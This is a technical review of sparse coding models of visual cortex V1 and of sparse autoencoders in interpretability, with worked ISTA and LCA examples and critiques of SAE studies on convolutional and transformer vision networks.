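The 1996 model also did not explain direction selectivity. Some simple cells respond to an edge moving left but much less to the same edge moving right, and an atom that is a still image cannot distinguish the two directions. In *Sparse Codes and Spikes*, Olshausen points out that V1 receptive fields are functions of time as well as space.

His model of video, published in 2003, therefore makes each atom a short film clip:

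I(x, y, t) = Σᵢ aᵢ(t) ∗ φᵢ(x, y, t)

The convolution runs only over time, so an atom can start at any moment, but different places in the frame need separate atoms. Training on natural video produced atoms that were localised edges drifting in one direction, like the receptive fields of direction-selective cells. One coefficient can describe several frames of a moving edge, whereas a dictionary of still patterns would need a new set of coefficients for each frame. The coefficients occurred in brief bursts, which Olshausen compares to the spikes of neurons.

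### How much of V1 remained unexplained

In 2005 Olshausen and Field estimated that as much as 85% of V1's function was still unexplained. According to the slides for *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, experiments had adequately sampled about 40% of V1's neurons, and the standard models explained 30 to 40% of the variance in those neurons' responses. Olshausen multiplied these figures to estimate that 12 to 16% of V1's function had been explained.

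The 40% is low mainly because electrode recordings tend to miss neurons that rarely fire, which may make up about half of the population. The second figure comes from tests with natural images and video. Olshausen and colleagues recorded from cats watching films and predicted each neuron's activity from its measured receptive field. For most neurons, the correlation between predicted and actual responses was below 0.5, so the predictions explained less than a quarter of the variance. One likely reason is that V1 neurons receive most of their input from other cortical neurons, while a receptive-field model describes only the effect of the image.

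The estimate is rough because it counts every poorly sampled neuron as wholly unexplained, although some may behave like well-studied ones. Neurons also respond differently to repeated showings of the same film, and no model of the image can predict that variation. Carandini and his co-authors estimate that, even with that variation excluded, the standard models explain at most about 40% of the variance in responses during natural viewing.

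The review contains conflicting views of how serious the failure is. One section describes simple cells in ferrets that viewed 500 photographs. For the best-predicted cell, predictions from a linear receptive field had a correlation of 0.73 with the actual responses, and the errors were mostly in the size of a response rather than in which pictures caused it. However, the worst failures in cats came from films, not still pictures.

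The 85% figure applies to models built around receptive fields, not to sparse coding itself. But the main support for sparse coding is that it predicts the shapes of those receptive fields, and even a perfect prediction would leave most of V1's behaviour during natural viewing unexplained.

Recordings of neural activity also support the idea that V1 uses a sparse code. Vinje and Gallant, whose recordings appear in Olshausen's slides, measured V1 responses to natural scenes that either filled only a neuron's receptive field or extended well beyond it. With the larger scenes, responses became sparser, and each spike carried up to 1.85 times as much information about the scene. These results don't show that the code serves to reconstruct the image.

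### From pixels to activity

Although the formulas are nearly the same, models of V1 and SAEs apply dictionary learning to different things:

| | Sparse coding model of V1 | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Pixels | Activation vectors |
| Atom | A pattern of light and dark | A direction in activation space |
| Coefficient | A prediction of one neuron's activity | The estimated strength of a feature |

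The neuroscientific equivalent of an SAE would be a dictionary trained on simultaneous recordings from many neurons. If the 1996 model were exactly right about V1, such a dictionary would add little, because each neuron would already hold one coefficient of a sparse code and the natural atoms would be single neurons. Interpretability researchers use SAEs because they expect the opposite, that superposition mixes several features in each neuron. The resemblance between the 1996 model's atoms and simple cells therefore does not directly support the claim that an SAE finds a network's features.

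A preference for sparse codes, applied to natural images, can lead to units like those in a real visual system. But the resemblance may come from the images rather than a shared mechanism, because edges are common in photographs and many learning methods produce units that respond to them. Rehn and Sommer list several methods that yield similar receptive fields, including learning features that change slowly over time, coding that tolerates changes of position and scale, and a simple version of matching pursuit that does not choose its atoms for the most efficient code. Independent component analysis gives nearly the same edges as the 1996 model, although they note that its usual form relies on a very similar notion of sparsity.

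Some researchers also doubt that efficient coding is V1's purpose. *V1 and information coding* argues that the retina has already removed much of the redundancy in correlations between pairs of pixels. The more complex redundancy that remains contains much of the useful information about objects, so it would make little sense for V1 to remove it as well. On this view, V1's huge number of neurons must serve some other function.

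The full distribution of receptive-field shapes is stronger evidence than the presence of edge-like fields, since it separated two models that both produced them. But evidence about the mechanism would have to come from how neurons interact. In the 1996 model, for example, input from other cortical neurons is subtracted from input from the eyes, whereas in Rehn and Sommer's model the two are multiplied. Berkes and Wiskott acknowledge that their own approach can explain what a response is for without necessarily explaining how the cortex produces it.

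### Comparing SAEs with the brain

Two recent studies train SAEs on activations and then compare the results with the brain. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the responses of vision transformers, which lack the local windows of convolutional networks, to natural images. They then showed the transformers striped patterns at 36 angles. For each atom, they measured how strongly its coefficient depended on the angle, and how far the angle could move from the preferred one before the response fell by half. For atoms with a clear preference, this distance was generally 15 to 40 degrees, which is similar to the range for V1 neurons.

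V1-like tuning to orientation therefore does not require convolution, but the measurement covers only part of what a V1 neuron does. Mohan and colleagues averaged each atom's coefficient over all positions in the image and used the energy model to combine the responses to shifted stripes. These steps remove most of the difference between simple and complex cells before the comparison, and they discard information about where in the image an atom responds. Olshausen and Field also warned about simplified stimuli like these stripes, because the response to them may not predict the response to a natural scene.

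*Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE atoms with brain recordings from eight people who viewed thousands of photographs in a scanner. The scanner measures blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. Mao and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of six image networks and, for each voxel, looked for the atom whose responses to the same photographs were most similar to the voxel's. The highest similarity was 0.76, but the average over voxels was 0.24. These similarities are equivalent to correlations, so 0.24 corresponds to about 6% of the variance.

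The average is low but higher than chance would produce, since the best of 150,000 unrelated atoms would reach only about 0.05 with 9,000 photographs. Atoms paired with voxels in a brain area that responds to faces were active on pictures of faces, and the same held for bodies, scenes, words and food.

However, Mao and colleagues left out the encoder's ReLU to match the processing of the brain data, so the comparison did not use the sparse codes. They compared each voxel with a weighted sum of the network's activations. The results therefore concern the encoder's directions and provide little evidence about sparsity. For most of the networks, the activations also came from a single vector that summarises the whole picture, whereas a voxel in V1 responds to a small part of it.

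The training method made more difference than the architecture. A convolutional network and a transformer, both trained to match pictures with captions, reached almost the same average similarity, 0.231 and 0.233. Four transformers trained in other ways ranged from 0.198 to 0.225. Mohan and colleagues likewise found that the training method affected orientation tuning more than anything else they varied. The similarity comparison included only one convolutional network, so it is weak evidence that the architectures are equivalent, but it gives no sign that SAEs on transformers match the brain better.

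Neither comparison shows that a network uses the atoms. Any system that responds differently to faces and landscapes will correlate to some extent with voxels that do the same, whatever it does with the information. Deleting the face atom and checking whether the network gets worse at recognising faces would test this more directly and require no brain data.

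## Recurrent inference and one-pass encoders

Sparse coding models of V1 find a code by adjusting it repeatedly, while an SAE computes one in a single pass. The repeated adjustment is a form of recurrence, but it refines the code for one fixed activation vector until the coefficients stop changing, whereas a recurrent network uses recurrence to take in new input at every step. Researchers can therefore run an iterative search on the activations of a feed-forward network, or a one-pass SAE on the states of a recurrent one.

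### Why overlapping atoms must compete

The atoms d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The activation vector x = (1, 0) contains only the first, but its dot products with the two atoms are 1 and 0.8, so simple projection switches both on. The resulting reconstruction, (1.64, 0.48), is much too large. A threshold of 0.85 would switch off the second atom, but it would also switch off the first whenever its strength was below 0.85.

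The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA, instead looks for the code a that minimises

½‖x − Da‖² + λ Σᵢ |aᵢ|

where the columns of the matrix D are the atoms. It repeats the update

a ← T(a + ηDᵀ(x − Da))

Here x − Da is the part of x that the code doesn't yet reconstruct, and η is the step size. The function T moves each coefficient towards zero by ηλ, or sets it to zero if it is already within that distance of zero.

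With λ = 0.1, η = 0.5 and both coefficients starting at zero, the first step gives (0.45, 0.35) and the second (0.535, 0.345). The first coefficient keeps rising and the second keeps falling until it reaches zero at step 21. The code settles at (0.9, 0), with the first coefficient slightly too small because of the L1 penalty. The second atom stays off because its dot product with the unexplained part of the input is 0.08, less than the penalty of 0.1.

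In 2008 Rozell and colleagues proposed the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which solves the same problem with a network of simple units. Each atom has a unit with an internal level uᵢ, which changes according to

τ duᵢ/dt = −uᵢ + dᵢᵀx − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢᵀdⱼ) aⱼ

The unit's output aᵢ is zero until uᵢ passes the threshold λ, and then equals uᵢ − λ (negative levels work the same way with the signs reversed). The first term makes the level decay, the second drives it towards the atom's match with the input, and the third subtracts the inhibition coming from other active units. The constant τ sets how fast the level changes. *Convergence and Rate Analysis of Neural Networks for Sparse Approximation* (2011) explains that units with more similar atoms can inhibit each other more strongly, but a unit inhibits others only while it is active. If two atoms have a negative dot product, the inhibition becomes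 excitation.

In the example, both units switch on at first. The first unit then pushes the second down to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08, which is below the threshold, so the LCA reaches the same code as ISTA. *WARP-LCA* (2024) shows that in a convolutional version, the competition between two feature maps depends on how their kernels overlap. Units too far apart for their kernels to overlap don't affect each other directly.

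### Contextual effects in the visual cortex

How strongly many V1 neurons respond to a stimulus depends on what surrounds it. Some respond less to a bar once it extends beyond their receptive field, an effect known as end-stopping. A fixed filter followed by a threshold, the form of an SAE's encoder, cannot explain many of these effects.

Zhu and Rozell (2013), in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, tested whether the LCA can reproduce these effects. They learned a dictionary from natural scenes, with four times as many atoms as input dimensions, and repeated published experiments on 72 of the model's units. They used the same settings throughout, and many of the effects appeared. For instance, as a bar grew longer, the direct input to an end-stopped unit levelled off, but inhibition kept growing from units that had receptive fields along the same line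 and described the long bar better.

The competition can also explain why a neuron's orientation tuning stays about equally narrow at every contrast. In the LCA, a stronger stimulus also makes the competing units more active, and they suppress the neuron's response. With a fixed threshold and no competition, a stronger stimulus would bring the responses to more orientations above the threshold and widen the tuning.

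However, some effects were weaker in the model than in recorded neurons:

| Effect | Neurons | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in preferred stimulus size at low contrast | 2.3 times | 1.16 times |
| Response with the most favourable surround, relative to no surround (high / low contrast) | 1.44 / 1.71 | 1.15 / 1.31 |
| Response left after adding a crossed grating (low / high contrast) | 0.11 / 0.71 | 0.59 / 0.95 |

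Zhu and Rozell suggest that part of the difference arises because the model's responses, unlike those of real neurons, don't level off at high contrast. The fit also depends on stopping the search early. They ran the model for 25 small time steps on each frame of a moving stimulus. When they let it settle fully, far too many units were completely suppressed by their surroundings.

*Constrained inference in sparse coding reproduces contextual effects* points out that most experiments used stimuli extending far beyond the neuron's receptive field, where the model has no direct connections. The mechanism can therefore account for only a small part of the evidence. The effects show that competition between overlapping atoms changes responses in ways that a single pass would miss, but they don't show that V1 performs sparse coding, because a rival model based on predictive coding also reproduces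 most of them.

### Replacing the search with one pass

If ISTA starts from zero with a step size of 1 and allows only positive coefficients, its first step is

a = ReLU(Dᵀx − λ)

This is an SAE encoder whose weights are the atoms and whose bias is −λ. Most SAEs learn separate encoder weights, which can correct for some of the overlap. With the two atoms above, the weights (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) give the correct code for every mixture. A one-pass encoder can therefore work when atoms overlap, but difficulty arises when there are more atoms than dimensions.

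Learning one function that computes the codes for all inputs is called amortised inference, because the computation used in training is spread over every later use. The amortisation gap is how much worse these codes are than the best codes found for each input separately. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every input.

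O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an SAE with a standard encoder must have such a gap under these conditions:

- There are more atoms than dimensions.
- Any combination of up to K atoms can occur, where K is at least 2.
- The activation vector contains enough information to recover the code.

Suppose an encoder always returned the correct code. Before the ReLU, its reading for atom 1 is a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries. Adding atom 2 to the input must leave this reading unchanged, so the encoder weights for atom 1 must be perpendicular to atom 2. Any pair of atoms can occur together, so the weights for each atom must be perpendicular to every other atom. With N atoms, this requires N independent readings, but a vector with M dimensions can provide only M. In the two-dimensional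 example with three colours, no direction that detects red is perpendicular to both green and blue. TopK has the same limitation because it passes on the readings of active atoms unchanged.

The theorem shows that some codes must be wrong, but not how many or by how much. It also requires exact coefficients. In *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017) prove that a single ReLU layer can identify which atoms are active with high probability. Their result requires nearly perpendicular atoms, encoder weights close to the true atoms, coefficients that are not too unequal, and very sparse codes. In their simulations, only about two of 4,096 atoms were active in a code.

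### How large the gap is in practice

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 known features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored methods mainly by the correlation between true and inferred coefficients. When they trained encoders directly on the true coefficients, one with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the coefficients, iterative sparse coding inferred the coefficients more than 10% better than the other methods, and its dictionary was about 10% better than the SAE's. Its advantage was smaller when some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real networks.

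They also trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms each on a layer of GPT-2 small, then had a language model describe 500 atoms from each and predict when they would be active. The predictions had a median F1 score of 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the ordinary SAE and the LCA. The more powerful encoder therefore produced atoms that were easier to describe, but the iterative LCA did not. The LCA also had the largest reconstruction error, which O'Neill and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation. These results don't show whether GPT-2 uses the atoms.

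### Matching pursuit in an SAE

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built an SAE around matching pursuit. Like orthogonal matching pursuit, their MP-SAE picks one atom at a time, but it doesn't refit the earlier coefficients and can pick the same atom again.

This solves the colour mixture that the one-pass encoder got wrong. Red at 1 and green at 0.5 give the vector (0.75, 0.43), and green's reading on it is zero. MP-SAE first picks red, with a coefficient of 0.75. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.43), where green's reading is 0.375, so MP-SAE picks green next. After four steps the coefficients are 0.94 and 0.47, and further steps bring them closer to the correct values of 1 and 0.5.

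Each step reduces the reconstruction error until the dictionary can explain nothing more. Researchers can therefore allow more active atoms after training without making the reconstruction worse. TopK SAEs, by contrast, often deteriorated when the number of active atoms differed from the number used in training.

On handwritten digits, MP-SAE reconstructed images better than four types of one-pass SAE at the same sparsity. The atoms in its full dictionary were more similar to each other, but the atoms it chose for any one image were less similar. It tended to pick atoms resembling whole digits first, then add pen strokes. It also reconstructed the activations of four large vision models more accurately.

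Better reconstruction has not reliably led to better interpretability. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that MP-SAEs on Gemma 2 2B reconstructed activations better than one-pass SAEs, but did worse at classification with a few atoms and took much longer to train. On Pythia 160M, however, methods that searched for codes, fully or in part, generally did better in intervention tests. Once the dictionary is fixed, a better search can't correct atoms that point in the wrong directions.

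Even a perfect search would not remove the biases of the dictionary-learning objective. Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* that an optimal dictionary never contains an atom that is active only when another atom is active. Such a dictionary can't contain both "animal" and "dog" in their ordinary senses, because every dog is an animal. So feature absorption can occur even without an amortisation gap.

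### The shapes an encoder can detect

An encoder also limits which concepts a single atom can identify. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes these limits by the region of activation space in which each atom is active. With ReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of JumpReLU, which keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. With either encoder, an atom can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. TopK keeps only the atoms with the largest values, so its regions are more flexible, but it separates concepts mainly by direction and activates the same number of atoms for every input.

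In the first experiment, each cluster of points in a plane stood for one concept. ReLU and JumpReLU identified a cluster far from the origin perfectly, but their F1 scores for a cluster close to the origin never exceeded 0.5, because no straight line separated it from the other clusters. In the second experiment, each cluster varied along 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when it allowed more active atoms than the cluster had dimensions.

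Hindupur and colleagues also designed an encoder called SpaDE, which measures the distance from the activation vector to learned reference points. SpaDE identified both clusters in the plane perfectly. It had the highest F1 scores on ten classes of photographs, using activations from DINOv2, a vision transformer. These tests favour SpaDE somewhat, because only one concept applies at a time, unlike in superposition.

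The limits could still matter for other architectures. The GRU's concentric layers lie at different distances from the origin, so no flat boundary can isolate one of them. In a convolutional network, a position showing clear sky may need fewer atoms than one showing leaves, but TopK with a fixed k gives both the same number.

### Convolutional activations

In theory, the amortisation gap should be larger when a dictionary uses wide kernels, because their shifted copies overlap. If a signal contains the flat kernel (½, ½, ½, ½) once, at strength 1, the dot products around it are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. One encoder pass with the kernel as its weights therefore switches on seven coefficients, while ISTA can reduce them to one. Learned encoder weights could remove some of the extra coefficients, as they did with the two atoms.

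An ordinary SAE on a convolutional layer avoids this problem because it codes each position separately. It could still have similar atoms for the same edge at slightly different alignments with the grid, and these would compete at the same position. How much this widens the gap depends on the learned atoms, not on convolution alone.

When shifted kernels overlap enough, a long flat signal can have several equally sparse codes. The activation vectors then no longer determine the code, so the theorem of O'Neill and colleagues doesn't apply. A better search can lower the loss, but it can't identify the correct code. The guarantees for matching pursuit may not apply either. Costa and colleagues cite a result that allows strong similarities within small, separate groups of atoms, but shifted kernels form a chain in which each copy overlaps the next.

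The wider gap is a prediction inferred from this theory. O'Neill and colleagues tested artificial vectors and GPT-2, not convolutional activations. They cite a related result from *Identifying interpretable visual features in artificial and biological neural systems* (2023), in which K-means clustering of convolutional activations scored higher on interpretability than SAEs. K-means assigns each vector to its nearest cluster centre, which amounts to a code with one active atom. But it also learns a different dictionary from an SAE's, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder.

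A direct test would be to keep a trained dictionary fixed, search for the best code at each position, and compare its loss with that of the encoder's code. Repeating this on a transformer, with similar sparsity and coherence, would show whether convolution makes a difference.

### Codes the network may not be able to read

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that if a code is wrong, any explanation based on it is also wrong, however good the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues worried instead that a strong search could recover features the network itself can't extract. O'Neill and colleagues reply that a simple encoder is too restrictive because transformer activations result from many rounds of computation. But even when a complicated process produces a vector, the next layer may be able to extract very little from it.

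The mixture of red and green shows how the two standards can conflict. Matching pursuit correctly finds green at strength 0.5. A neuron in the next layer that uses the green direction as its weights, followed by ReLU, outputs zero. Its output stays at zero if a researcher subtracts the green, because its input falls from 0 to −0.5. The output of a neuron that uses the red direction does change, from 0.75 to 1. The iterative code correctly describes how the vector was made, but the one-pass code, (0.75, 0, 0), matches these neurons' outputs before the subtraction.

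Other neurons, or several layers together, might still recover the green. A recurrent network could also separate overlapping features over several steps, as the LCA does, so it might recover every feature that an iterative search finds. To test this, researchers could remove an atom that only the iterative search detects and check whether the network's later behaviour changes as they would expect from the atom's label. They would also need to subtract random vectors of the same length for comparison, since any large enough change to an activation vector can affect the output.

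## What dictionaries find in convolutional networks

Around 2020, researchers tried to explain the image classifier InceptionV1 one neuron at a time, treating each channel as a neuron. They got stuck on channels that respond to several unrelated things. Gorton later trained SAEs on the network's first five layers to see whether superposition caused these mixed responses.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

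Gorton trained the SAEs on activation vectors from ten positions in each image in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train InceptionV1. Most positions show background and produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with probability proportional to the size of their activations. Each SAE was trained on roughly ten million different vectors, with about 500 passes over them, for a total of 5 billion. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many atoms as the layers had channels.

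Several atoms were easier to describe than the channels that contributed most to them. One atom in the second layer responds to gradual changes in brightness. Researchers had been unable to classify its main channel, which the SAE split into atoms for colour contrasts, striped patterns and brightness gradients at various angles. In the fifth layer, mixed3b, the SAE split a channel that responded most to boundaries with fur on one side into one atom for boundaries in general and another for fur.

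The best-studied channels in mixed3b are curve detectors, each of which responds to curves at one orientation. Earlier work had found gaps between the orientations they covered. Gorton showed the network artificial curves of many angles and radii. Some atoms closely matched the known channels, while others responded to orientations that no channel covered.

These new detectors may not be separate features. Orientation is continuous, so an SAE can place an atom at any angle. If the network represents a curve's angle by the relative strength of neighbouring detectors, an SAE could add an atom for an intermediate angle even if no later layer responds specifically to that angle. Deleting the atom and checking how later layers respond to curves at that angle would help show whether the network uses it as a separate feature.

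Another channel in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE represented it mainly with three atoms, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third atom was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum coefficient of the double-curve atom fell, while the maximum coefficients of the two single-curve atoms grew. Shrinkage alone cannot explain this growth, because an L1 penalty pulls all coefficients down.

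Suppose the two single-curve atoms are perpendicular, and both curves appear at one position with strength 1. Using two separate atoms incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while using one atom pointing midway between them incurs only 1.41. A stronger penalty should therefore favour the double atom if the curves often occur together. It shrank instead, which suggests that the curves usually occur apart and supports Gorton's suspicion. But the researcher chooses the penalty, so the trend can't show which description the network uses.

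Gorton presents these results as examples that seem representative, but does not defend them systematically. Gorton checked each atom at ten levels of activation, which guards against labels that fit only the strongest cases, but did not delete any atoms or measure effects on later layers or on the classification.

### Features spread across branches

From its fourth layer on, InceptionV1 processes each position through parallel branches with different kernel sizes, then joins their outputs into one activation vector. Gorton expected each feature to be in the branch whose kernel size suited it best, and so at first trained dictionaries on a single branch per layer, the 3 by 3 branch in the fourth layer and the 5 by 5 branch in mixed3b.

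A later experiment on the whole of mixed3b contradicted this. Some atoms had almost no weight on the 5 by 5 branch, and even the most specialised had only about 80% of their weight there. Many seemed to be spread over several branches. Curve detectors were among the most specialised, so the original choice of branch suited them unusually well. In a preliminary test on a much later layer, mixed5b, a small fraction of atoms were concentrated in the 5 by 5 branch and most were spread more widely.

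The right input for an SAE is therefore the whole layer's vector at a position. Suppose two features have the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8), and only the first coordinate belongs to the branch under study. The features look identical within that branch, so a branch-specific SAE can give them only one atom. Deleting this atom would also leave 64% of each feature's squared length in place. Gorton notes that the atoms found by branch-specific SAEs remain valid, but that these SAEs miss other features.

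Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on whole layers from the start, covering the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. Each SAE had 32 active atoms per position and was trained on about a billion vectors. Bozoukov took the ten largest vectors from each image, which favoured large activations even more than Gorton's sampling did. Atoms with much of their weight on the 5 by 5 branches tended to concern complex shapes in mixed4a and animals in the later layers. Many colour atoms in mixed4d relied on a branch with 1 by 1 kernels.

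It is hard to say how specialised these atoms are. Bozoukov counts one animal atom in mixed4c as specialised because about 40% of its length lies in the 5 by 5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 channels. But a direction spread evenly over all the channels would have √(64/512), or about 35%, of its length in that branch, since it is the squared lengths that add up across branches.

Some atoms in mixed4b and mixed4c responded only to animals on the left or right side of the picture. A translation-equivariant network would not produce such atoms, but real networks can learn position from their padding. Here, an SAE that received activations from one position at a time apparently found information about position mixed with content.

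Bozoukov also traced connections between layers by removing the whole activation vector at one position, finding the position in the next layer that changed most, and looking for the atom most similar to that position's vector. Because this intervention removes the whole vector, it can't show what a single atom does.

### Deleting atoms from an aircraft classifier

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) deleted single atoms from ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network, and measured the effect on its output. The network had been retrained to distinguish 70 families of aircraft, which it did with 92.2% accuracy. The SAE had 8,192 atoms. It received the final feature maps one position at a time, as 49 vectors of 768 numbers per picture, and explained 99.8% of their variance.

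Sharma chose eight atoms that were easy to describe, including ones for cockpits, landing gear and the struts between a biplane's wings. None matched its description perfectly. The atom for rear landing gear, for example, was sometimes active on engines, and its 50 strongest patches all came from pictures of Boeing 737s. For each atom's 50 strongest patches, Sharma either blurred the patch in the picture or deleted the atom by setting its coefficient to zero inside the network. As controls, Sharma blurred a random patch or deleted a random atom. The table gives the average drop in the correct class's score (before the network converts scores to probabilities) and the share of predictions that changed.

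| Intervention | Fall in score: chosen / random | Changed predictions: chosen / random |
|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 / 0.080 | 1.5% / 0.5% |
| Blur 3 by 3 patches | 4.503 / 1.074 | 22% / 4.5% |
| Delete atom at one position | 0.007 / 0.000 | 0% / 0% |
| Delete atom at all positions | 0.098 / 0.000 | 0% / 0% |

The atoms point to parts of the picture that matter, but deleting them hardly affects the classifier. This is partly because the network's next step averages the 49 positions, so a change at one position reaches the classifier at a forty-ninth of its size. Deleting the atom at every position had 14 times the effect. Blurring part of the picture is also a much cruder change, because it removes everything the network could learn from that part, including what many other atoms describe.

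Sharma suggests that the classifier combines evidence from many atoms and positions, and proposes deleting groups of related atoms. If the classifier does work this way, small effects from deleting single atoms are compatible with faithful atoms, but equally compatible with atoms that split one feature into many fragments.

The control for deletion is also weak. In a sparse code, an atom chosen at random is usually inactive, and deleting an inactive atom changes nothing, whatever it represents. A more informative control would be another atom that is active on the same patch at a similar strength.

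*SALVE* (2025) instead takes its vector from after the averaging step, in the older convolutional network ResNet-18. Each picture then gives one vector of 512 numbers, and an edit to it reaches the classifier without being averaged with other positions. But an average of sparse codes need not be sparse. If each of 49 positions used 20 atoms that no other position used, their average would use 980. An SAE on the averaged vector must find a new, sparser description, and its atoms no longer show where in the picture a feature appears.

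### Atoms and class directions

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries across architectures by training separate SAEs on two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and ResNet-50, and three vision transformers. Their main concern was instability between training runs. Two TopK SAEs trained on the transformer DINOv2 with different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only 0.54 between matched atoms.

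Their remedy is to group the activation vectors into 32,000 clusters and restrict every atom to a weighted average of the cluster centres, with non-negative weights that add up to one. A relaxed version allows a small departure from this average. On DINOv2, it explained 89% of the variance, the same as TopK, and raised the stability score to 0.93.

Some of this stability may be built into the method, because the published pseudocode fixes the cluster centres and starts each atom at one of them. Runs that share centres therefore also share starting atoms. The atoms also became more alike, with a dictionary coherence of 0.97 on DINOv2, compared with 0.73 for TopK. This similarity makes it harder for an encoder to identify which atom is active.

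Fel and colleagues compared the atoms with the weight vectors that the network's final classification step uses to compute each class's score. For each class, they found the atom with the highest cosine similarity to the class's weight vector, then averaged these similarities over the classes. An average of 1 means that every class has an atom pointing in exactly the same direction as its weight vector.

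| Network | TopK, 512 atoms | TopK, 32,000 atoms | Relaxed archetypal, 512 atoms | Relaxed archetypal, 32,000 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Vision transformer | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions, the size given for ConvNeXt, would score about 0.07 with 512 atoms and 0.09 with 32,000. TopK scores only slightly higher on ConvNeXt, and enlarging its dictionary doesn't help. The two convolutional networks' scores differ from each other at least as much as from the transformer's, so they aren't evidence that convolution itself makes class directions harder to find.

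The archetypal atoms have an advantage on this test that may have little to do with faithfulness. Pictures of one class tend to produce similar vectors near the end of a classifier, so an average of them will often point towards that class. A high score shows that a dictionary contains directions the classifier's last step uses, but it doesn't show that the other atoms are right.

Another test used collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20, with one atom available per object. For each object, Fel and colleagues looked for the atom and threshold that best predicted its presence. On ResNet, the predictions were right 81.5% of the time with TopK, 83.7% with independent component analysis, and 96.3% with the archetypal version. Results on the transformers were similar. Always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set, so the TopK result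 is less impressive than it looks. Neither this test nor the one on class directions involved changing the network's activations.

### One dictionary for several networks

If different architectures represent the same features, one dictionary might serve them all. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on three vision networks to reconstruct the activations of all three from a code computed from any one of them. The reconstructions explained 59 to 77% of the variance in a network's activations when the code came from that network, and 25 to 45% when it came from another. However, all three networks were transformers, and each had its own atoms, with only the numbering of the atoms shared.

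Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, included ConvNeXt and made the networks share the atoms themselves. Their method has four steps:

1. A fixed random matrix for each network converts its final-layer vectors to 768 numbers.
2. A single encoder computes a code with at most 32 active atoms out of 6,144.
3. A learned gate divides each coefficient between a shared dictionary and a private one for that network.
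4. The two dictionaries' outputs add up to the reconstruction.

Training also rewards the networks for giving the same picture similar shared codes.

For ConvNeXt and two transformers, the reconstructions explained 63% of the variance on average, and the shared dictionary alone explained 58 to 59%. ConvNeXt's private atoms alone explained 6%, less than those of either transformer, so the convolutional network did not need an unusually large set of features of its own. Adding a third transformer lowered the variance explained by the shared dictionary alone to about 55%.

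Even when reconstruction is good, two networks' codes for the same picture could differ. To test this, Zhu and Luo took the shared reconstruction of a picture from one network and searched for the same picture among the shared reconstructions from another. With all four networks and about 5,000 pictures, the correct picture ranked first in 3% of searches and among the top 50 in 21%, compared with 0.02% and 1% by chance. The networks' codes clearly have something in common, but usually not enough to identify a picture.

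Searching with the vectors from step 1 did no better than chance in the main experiment, which used three transformers. This baseline was unlikely to succeed because each network has its own coordinates and its own random matrix. A linear map fitted between two networks would have been a fairer comparison.

The intervention test also covered only those three transformers. Zhu and Luo trained a new linear classifier on the converted vectors, then kept or removed the ten atoms that contributed most to the correct class. Keeping only those atoms preserved 62 to 88% of the classifier's predictions, while removing them preserved 26 to 48%. The atoms therefore carry information about the class, but the test doesn't show that the original networks use it, because the classifier wasn't part of them.

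### An encoder that sees neighbouring positions

All the SAEs so far code each position without looking at its neighbours. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the encoder with a convolution:

z = TopK(Conv(X)), x̂ = zD + b

Here X is the whole grid of activation vectors, z holds a code for every position, the rows of D are the atoms, and b is a constant offset. With a 1 by 1 window, the design reduces to the ordinary TopK SAE. It was trained on a middle layer of a convolutional DINOv3 model that the paper calls "ResNeXt Large".

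A wider window could reduce the amortisation gap. The proof that a one-pass encoder must make errors assumes more atoms than inputs, and a 3 by 3 window gives the encoder nine times as many inputs. The extra inputs help only if neighbouring vectors contain evidence about which atoms are active at the centre, which is plausible because they depend on overlapping parts of the image.

The design also suits transcoders, the variant that predicts a layer's output from its input. If the layer is a convolution, an encoder with the same window receives the same input as the layer. Bricken and colleagues defended the ordinary encoder by its resemblance to a transformer layer, and one can make a similar argument for a convolutional encoder here.

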